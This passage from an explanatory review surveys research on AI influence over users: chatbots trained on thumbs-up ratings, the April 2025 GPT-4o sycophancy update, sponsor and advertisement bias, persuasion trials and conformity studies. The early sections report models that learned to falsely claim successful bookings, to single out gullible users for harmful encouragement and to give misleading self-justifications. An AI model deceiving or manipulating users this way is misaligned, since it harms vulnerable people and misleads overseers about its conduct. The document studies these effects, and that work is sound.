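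Carroll and colleagues mention several reasons a system might never act on such an incentive, including too little data, too little training and a learning process that settles on a mediocre strategy. A system that can barely affect its users also gains little from trying.

Designers can try to remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do or by heavily penalising influence on users. They can instead hide it by training the system on a deliberately wrong causal model in which its outputs don't affect the user's tastes. Both approaches require someone to draw the diagram first, which is often difficult. For instance, researchers don't agree on where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin, so they may disagree about which nodes to protect.

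### Training chatbots on users' approval

A chatbot's developer can optimize for thumbs-up ratings instead of clicks. The data are free, and satisfied users are good for business. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how this might go wrong. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

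The researchers had the chatbot talk to users simulated by language models. These users gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rest. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. They ran the experiment in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

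- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that supported them. The model came to encourage them, in some cases with practical advice.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and the users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to report a successful booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
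- **Advice.** Users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking, and gave better feedback later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model came to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the same pattern.

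It is not very surprising that a chatbot trained on approval for encouraging theft ends up encouraging it. Williams and colleagues accept that many real people would prefer hard truths in a therapy-like conversation, so they divided the simulated therapy users into a majority who rewarded good advice and a minority who rewarded harmful support. The minority's background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

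Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because it pleases both groups. In two cases that differed only in the user's character, the model responded harmfully only to the vulnerable user. The effect occurred even when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

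Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The models often scored no worse on them after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared entirely. A benchmark that includes no one like the vulnerable users cannot detect a model that mistreats only them.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm to the therapy users. They also had another language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the false reports of success and left the model steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

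The researchers also looked at the reasoning the therapy model wrote before it answered. The model almost always justified a harmful reply as being for the user's own good, even in cases the researchers had designed to make this difficult. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But it does suggest that a developer who asked the model to explain itself would have got a misleading answer.

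All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments show that a simple training method can find and exploit a small group of users who reward bad behaviour, but they don't show how many real users are like that.

The results from Williams and colleagues also don't support the argument about long horizons. Their main experiments covered only one or two exchanges. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. The chatbots exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, so they didn't need to change the users' preferences.

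### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, a version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then ran on, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

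OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

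Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The worked example suggests how that can happen. Raising w from 0.80 to 0.85 doesn't change which item the system shows, and neither does lowering it a little. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 switches every recommendation from B to A. A chatbot's training is far more complicated, but two separately harmless adjustments could take it past a similar threshold.

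OpenAI's checks before release also looked good. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those for the old one. The users seemed to like it. But the test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which favour a more flattering model if people enjoy flattery, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too eager to please. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

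OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also committed to holding back a model for behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good. That last commitment deals most directly with what happened in April, when the company released the model despite a warning from its testers because the A/B tests looked good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant rating, but a system trained to maximise it would be optimising over many steps, which would give it the incentive to change users that Carroll and colleagues describe.

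The account comes from OpenAI, which presented it as an early assessment and did not publish the data behind it. As in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, user ratings pushed a model towards telling people what they wanted to hear, but OpenAI did not report that the model had picked out vulnerable users.

### A seller's interest without retraining

Besides training a chatbot to increase a score, a company can make it favour a seller by changing the text it receives. The company can do this in an afternoon, without changing the model.

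The simplest way to make a system act against the user's interest is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. Wu and colleagues (2026) put a mild hint about sponsorship in the prompt of a flight-booking assistant, and most of the 23 models they tested recommended the sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%.

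Maier and colleagues also found that the rates fell to 1.0% and zero when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models were evidently able to compare the flights fairly, but a user who doesn't know that the assistant has a sponsor has little reason to ask for one.

An advertisement can affect a chatbot's answers even when no one instructs the chatbot to favour anything. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this with drugs in a November 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They described a patient to 12 models, from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked for a treatment. In some runs they placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case, without changing the patient's details or the available treatments. The study covered 33 medical scenarios and 258,559 answers.

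Large language models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the advertisement and 35% without it, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). In four combinations of a model and a scenario, the share rose from zero to 100%. The shift varied widely between developers. In an earlier version of the paper, it was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about two for Anthropic's, according to Inc. Russia.

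The advertisements influenced recommendations when several treatments were reasonable and the model had to choose one. They did not clearly increase recommendations of inferior drugs or unsupported supplements. When models chose the advertised drug in written answers, they repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims and disclosed the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. In other answers, they repeated 19.4% of the claims.

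Omar and colleagues did not examine whether the altered recommendations changed prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health, as Infobae's *Anuncios de medicamentos pueden influir en los consejos médicos de la IA* (2026) makes clear. They also put the advertisements into the text themselves, so the results don't show how often advertisements alter recommendations in commercial chatbots. If two drugs work equally well, a patient who gets the advertised one might lose nothing, or she might pay more or have a side effect that the other drug doesn't cause.

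The models gained nothing from choosing the advertised drug, since no score depended on it. The seller stood to gain, and the advertisement was enough to shift the advice in the seller's favour. A doctor who checked the answers one at a time would probably find most of them acceptable, because the recommended drug was usually a reasonable choice. The researchers therefore suggest that developers run the same cases with and without the advertisement and compare the recommendations.

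## Experiments on influence by argument

To test whether an AI system's arguments change people's views, researchers usually ask participants to rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk by text with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rate the statement again. They choose at random which participants have this conversation and which have a neutral one or none at all.

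Recent models move the average rating by roughly 10 points in about ten minutes. Most of that change disappears within a year. The arguments that change opinions most are not the most effective at getting people to act.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant on one of 707 political issues. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

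GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further in conversation than with a 200-word written message, a 41% larger effect. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model's persuasiveness comes from its size, its later training, its instructions or its knowledge of the person. The effects of size and training are hard to separate because companies put their largest models through their own elaborate post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The researchers therefore gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training, with 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points of persuasion.

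Among the companies' own models, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. That is slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade, in two ways. First, they had a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference. The second method used another model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the participant's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the persuasive effect of two versions of Llama by 2.3 points. The smaller version rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone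 without a large budget could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the previous year. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

To test how instructions affect persuasion, the researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

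Personalisation had the least effect. The researchers told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. But the details came from a short questionnaire, and a company with years of someone's private messages might personalise more effectively.

### More claims, less accuracy

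The prompt to supply facts probably worked because it led models to make more claims. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

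The researchers randomised the prompts and the training, not the number of claims, so this does not quite prove that the claims cause the persuasion. A prompt that produces more facts may also produce longer or more confident messages.

The researchers then had a model with web access check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When GPT-4o's March version was prompted to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies also reduced accuracy slightly.

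One possible explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones. To test this, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the result fits the simpler explanation that a model required to make dozens of factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

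The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Conversations under those settings contained 22 claims on average, about 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as requiring trustworthy evidence, so such a conversation would not qualify, even if everything in it looked like a reason.

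### Contests with debaters and canvassers

These experiments compared AI systems with each other or with no persuasion. Some of the same researchers then compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that they have since extended. They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to supply information. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes and did not know whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

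The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves. The researchers offered them up to £1,000 for the best performance, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
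| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

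The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models to the debaters' pace and limited their messages to about the same length as the debaters'. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

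The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send more information in the same time. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

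Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to changes of opinion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the accuracy of what people hear depends heavily on who builds the system and how.

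In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was small, though still larger than the human persuaders'.

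### From changed opinions to changed behaviour

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so in a fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. This is the strongest test of behaviour in this group of studies, because the money and the charity were real and the human competitors were experienced. The competitors were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

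Compared with a neutral chat with an AI, a conversation with a canvasser raised participants' average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The amounts were small, and it is probably easier to give away a bonus received minutes earlier than savings. The canvassers were also limited to text, so participants couldn't see or hear them. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. The first conversation had raised money, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave this time.

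Conversations with AI have a similar immediate effect on political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation also raised donations to the organisations by about eight pence per person.

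The models and prompts that changed opinions most were no better than others at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight prompts in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. A prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The best prompt for signatures, which let the model mix all the techniques, raised the rate by 23.7 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points.

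Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and prompting action affect different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who did not yet support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. For example, someone who already loves ancient woodland may only need to be asked to sign, without being given more facts about trees.

Given the missing correlation, researchers can't assume, as they often do, that the prompt that changes opinions most will also get the most people to vote, donate or sign. But the result doesn't show that opinions are irrelevant to action. The correlation was measured across a few prompts and models, not across individual people, and all eight prompts in the second experiment were fairly effective at getting signatures, which left little variation to explain.

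### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

A system that is good at supplying facts can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect persisted two months later and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

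The dialogues also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that had not been discussed, and changed what participants said they intended to do about such theories. The researchers have posted a correction archive for the study, titled *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Its description still lists the reduction in conspiracy belief as about 20%.

The conspiracy study shows that fact-heavy persuasion can be accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. One likely reason is that the model was arguing for true conclusions. A chatbot that has to argue for one side of a disputed policy may run short of good evidence sooner than one arguing that the moon landings were real.

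Later work extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have a long history of harm. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that it works on these too. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, from the original team, are co-authors, so the study is not an independent check.

A 2026 preprint by Costello and others, cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' review of earlier work, found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether such dialogues do good therefore depends on what the operator asks the model to argue, and someone whose mind has just been changed may not be able to tell whether she was misled.

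### A comparison with ordinary leaflets

A chatbot can look effective simply because the control group got nothing useful. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led from the University of Pennsylvania, that avoided this problem. The trial studied 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer, but were not known to have been vaccinated.

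According to BiotechHunter's *Conversations With AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, some parents chatted with a chatbot for three minutes about their main concern about the vaccine. Others spent three minutes with 589 to 680 words of material from their country's health agency, and another group received no message. In an earlier write-up, with 930 parents, two versions of the chatbot immediately raised intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

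ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that intentions to vaccinate children against HPV rose most among parents who read the official material. After 15 days, the official material and one version of the chatbot still had an advantage over no message. After 45 days, only the official material did. Neither the official material nor any version of the chatbot increased the number of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

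The senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, told Penn Engineering in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test."

The result seems to conflict with the political experiments, in which conversation was much more persuasive than a written message. But that message was only 200 words, about a third as long as the vaccine material. If AI systems persuade mainly by delivering a lot of information quickly, a good leaflet has much the same advantage, and a three-minute conversation has little time to do better.

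The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine has reported on another trial, in which a vaccine chatbot for parents raised HPV vaccination among middle-school girls. That trial randomised groups of people rather than individuals and measured actual uptake. The Penn-led trial does not rule out such an effect. The safer conclusion from it is that one brief chat is no improvement on the written information that health agencies already have.

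### Counting manipulative attempts and their effects

A change of opinion doesn't show whether the model gave good reasons or exploited a weakness. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately from its results. They ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, one of the company's own models, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

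Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements, and they revealed this at the end. Each participant got one of three treatments:

- a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques
- a chatbot with a hidden goal but no such instructions, which the researchers told not to deceive anyone
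- a set of cards that argued for one side, with no AI involved

To measure attempts at manipulation, the researchers had another language model look for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot, which was only given a goal to pursue. The researchers counted techniques only for public policy, where they had checked the judging model against human ratings.

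The measure of success was how each chatbot compared with the cards. In the policy task, participants could also sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to what they thought was a real campaign group. In the other tasks, they could invest a bonus or give up part of it for a trial of the supplement.

Among people who started out preferring the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the chatbot with manipulative instructions, 62% after talking to the one without, and 35% after reading the cards. The table gives such results as odds ratios. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same with the chatbot as with the cards, and a ratio of 2 means they were twice as high with the chatbot. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

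| Subject | Switched sides (instructions to manipulate) | Switched sides (goal only) | Committed money (instructions to manipulate) | Committed money (goal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

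In public policy, the chatbot with manipulative instructions used the techniques more than three times as often, but its success rate was not significantly higher. On this evidence, a developer can't use the number of manipulative messages a model sends to estimate how many people it will influence. A low success rate also would not remove the process harm that El-Sayed and colleagues see in manipulation.

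Manipulative instructions did make a difference in health, where 55% of participants switched with the chatbot that had these instructions, compared with 41% for the other chatbot and 46% for the cards. The researchers didn't count techniques in the health conversations, so they can't say whether the techniques were responsible.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual techniques in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to discredit other sources were associated with more. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

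The differences between topics are also hard to interpret. The chatbot may have done well in finance because people could ask it to explain unfamiliar terms, which is a legitimate way to influence someone. It may have done badly in health because its safety training made it dull, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The cards were also unusually effective in health, possibly because they were written as reviews by other users, and this made the chatbot look worse by comparison.

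Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks, but their existing beliefs strengthened less. A company that tests its model only on British and American users, or only on political questions, could therefore badly misjudge its effects in other countries or on other subjects.

### What these designs cannot show

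Almost everyone in these experiments was paid for their attention. Many stayed longer than they had to, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had still signed up for a study. A campaign first has to get voters to open the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues think this difficulty may limit AI persuasion more than any lack of skill. Studying unpaid people in a natural setting can raise ethical problems. One team drew strong objections for testing AI-written arguments on Reddit users without telling them.

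Most participants also had only one conversation on a given subject, usually lasting less than 15 minutes. People talk to chatbots week after week, and a single session can't show whether the effects would add up. Repeated arguments might keep an opinion from fading, but they might also bore people or teach them to discount what the chatbot says. Long-term effects matter even more when the advice concerns the user's own life, and measuring them requires trials that track how people fare afterwards.

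Many of the outcomes are statements about what a person thinks or plans. Participants might tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, although this is unlikely to explain an effect that is still present months later. A more ordinary problem is that people may not act on their stated intentions. In the vaccine trial, parents said they were more willing to vaccinate but did not report doing so any more often. Where researchers did measure actions, these took little effort or money, such as a signature or a donation of up to a pound. They are real behaviour, but weak evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to change how she votes or to move her pension.

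Finally, each participant in these experiments heard from one persuader arguing for one side, and no second chatbot argued the other. Someone who heard 37 claims in favour of a policy had to think of the objections herself. A voter in an election might hear from two campaigns with equally good chatbots, and then talk to her sister. The opposing arguments could cancel out, or the side that reached her more often could persuade her.

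## Experiments on influence by example

A user of the walking app might start going out every morning because the cartoon neighbour does. Her step count wouldn't show why she copied the neighbour, because at least three processes could produce the same walk:

- **Imitation.** She picks up the habit from seeing it, without taking it as evidence of anything or feeling any pressure.
- **Information.** She treats the neighbour's behaviour as evidence, for example that a walk before work is manageable.
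- **Conformity.** She goes along because she doesn't want to be the odd one out, even if she privately thinks the neighbour is wrong.

To separate the processes by which example influences people, an experiment needs a control condition that removes one process and leaves the others. Having people answer in private removes most of the pressure to conform. If the system chooses at random between two equally good options, its choice carries no information about which is better. A later test without the system shows whether people learned anything or were only following it at the time.

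An AI system's example could teach people what is normal, what works, or how to speak and judge. The evidence for each of these effects is weaker than the evidence on argument. The largest experiments on chatbots' arguments had 76,977 participants, while the best-known robot study had 103. Most outcomes in the experiments on example are also judgements about lines, faces or words, rather than actions such as donations or signatures.

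### What is normal

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in 32% of those rounds.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated this with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The robots looked at the screen, gave their answers aloud and occasionally turned to look at the participant, who always answered last.

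The researchers first tested 60 adults, who did the task either alone, with three human assistants, or with the three robots. The human assistants made people significantly less accurate in the rigged rounds, and 83% of the wrong answers in that group matched the assistants'. The robots had no significant effect.

They then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children with the robots were less accurate when the robots answered incorrectly, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. There were only two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The children did no worse when the robots answered correctly, which suggests that the robots weren't simply distracting them.

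Vollmer and colleagues interpret this as conformity because the right answer was obvious, but they don't know how well the children thought the robots could see. A child who believes that robots measure things well has a reason to trust them over her own eyes, and would then be treating their answers as information. The experimenter also treated the robots as fellow participants, so the children may have been deferring to an adult. A version with private written answers would help to settle this, since Asch's participants resisted the group more when they wrote their answers down. If children still gave the robots' answers on paper, social pressure would be a poor explanation.

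The study had no group of children who sat with other children, because it is hard to get child actors to play the part convincingly. It therefore can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates would. The adult result is also less certain than the paper's title suggests, because an experiment with 20 people per group could easily have missed a modest effect.

Adults may respond more to an AI system that seems to be in the same position as they are. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan. In a text chat, an AI agent tried to persuade each participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, it also tried to persuade a second agent, called Yuu, in the same chat. Yuu expressed scepticism at first. In two of these groups it changed its position in the third of five turns, and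 in the other it stayed sceptical throughout. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

Sasaki and Inaba measured attitude change on a five-point scale. The differences between the groups were as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in attitude change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Yuu persuaded, after a friendly chat, against Yuu unpersuaded, after a friendly chat | 0.63 | Yes |
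| Yuu persuaded, after a friendly chat, against Yuu persuaded, no friendly chat | 0.43 | Yes |
| No Yuu, against Yuu unpersuaded, after a friendly chat | 0.36 | Yes |
| Yuu persuaded, after a friendly chat, against no Yuu | 0.27 | No |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use an AI peer to promote healthy eating. Adding a peer who was persuaded did not reliably work better than having no peer. The results show more clearly that a peer who stayed unconvinced discouraged people from eating healthily.

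Participants' own acceptance of the advice jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in. This is only indirect evidence of conformity, because they rated each turn after the whole conversation had finished. They had also practised judging whether Yuu had been persuaded, so many could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Part of the jump was a recovery, because in the first two turns, while Yuu was still sceptical, participants accepted the advice less than people who had no peer did.

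Yuu also gave arguments while setting an example. It raised objections and then explained, for instance, that small changes felt easier. Participants might have responded to that reason rather than to Yuu's change of mind. A fairer test would compare a peer who gives reasons for agreeing, a peer who just agrees, and a persuader who only gives the same reasons. The study also measured whether participants said they wanted to eat better, and did not check what they ate. Whether it is ethical to stage such a peer is a separate question.

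Other experiments with adults have had mixed results. Vollmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adults didn't conform to four similar robots. Adults did conform in an experiment by Salomons and colleagues, cited by Sasaki and Inaba, that used a different task.

### Bad examples and bad advice

A machine that cheats might make cheating seem normal. A 2021 review that divided AI systems into role models, advisers, partners and delegates concluded that machines were less of a concern than people as unethical role models. The evidence was mixed, but on balance it suggested that adults don't conform to machines as they do to people.

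That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the evidence came from tasks with no moral content, such as judging the lengths of lines. The researchers also made exceptions for children, who seemed more open to a machine's influence, including on what they regard as wrong, and for people online, who can copy a machine they mistake for a person.

More recent work has begun to test moral judgements. Sasaki and Inaba cite a 2024 study by Bocian, Gonidis and Everett in which AI avatars put social pressure on people judging someone's moral character. The study tested how people judged someone else rather than whether they would behave badly themselves.

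Advice seems to be more dangerous than example. In a large die-rolling experiment where people could profit by breaking the rules, advice to be dishonest had an equally strong effect whether it came from an AI system or a person. Advice may be more dangerous because people tend to break rules only as far as they can justify it to themselves. An adviser can supply a justification, but people who only see a machine cheat have to find their own.

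This contrast rests on comparing different experiments with different tasks. A direct test would let some people watch an AI player misreport its die rolls, give others written advice to misreport theirs, and give a third group neither, with the same money at stake for everyone. If watching affected people only when others could see their reports, that would suggest conformity. If people cheated only after seeing the AI player go unpunished, they had probably learned something about the risk of cheating.

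### What works

An example can also show people a better way to do something. The board game Go is useful for studying this because records of professional games go back decades and programs now play better than any human. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored the quality of each move with KataGo, a later superhuman program. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is:

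Decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97%.

To measure each game's novelty, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier recorded game, then subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first departs from the records at move 10 scores 50, and one that departs at move 20 scores 40.

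Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to depart from previously recorded games earlier in play. Before 2016, a novel move scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than a familiar one, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the two became almost equal in quality.

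The simplest explanation is that players memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested it in several ways:

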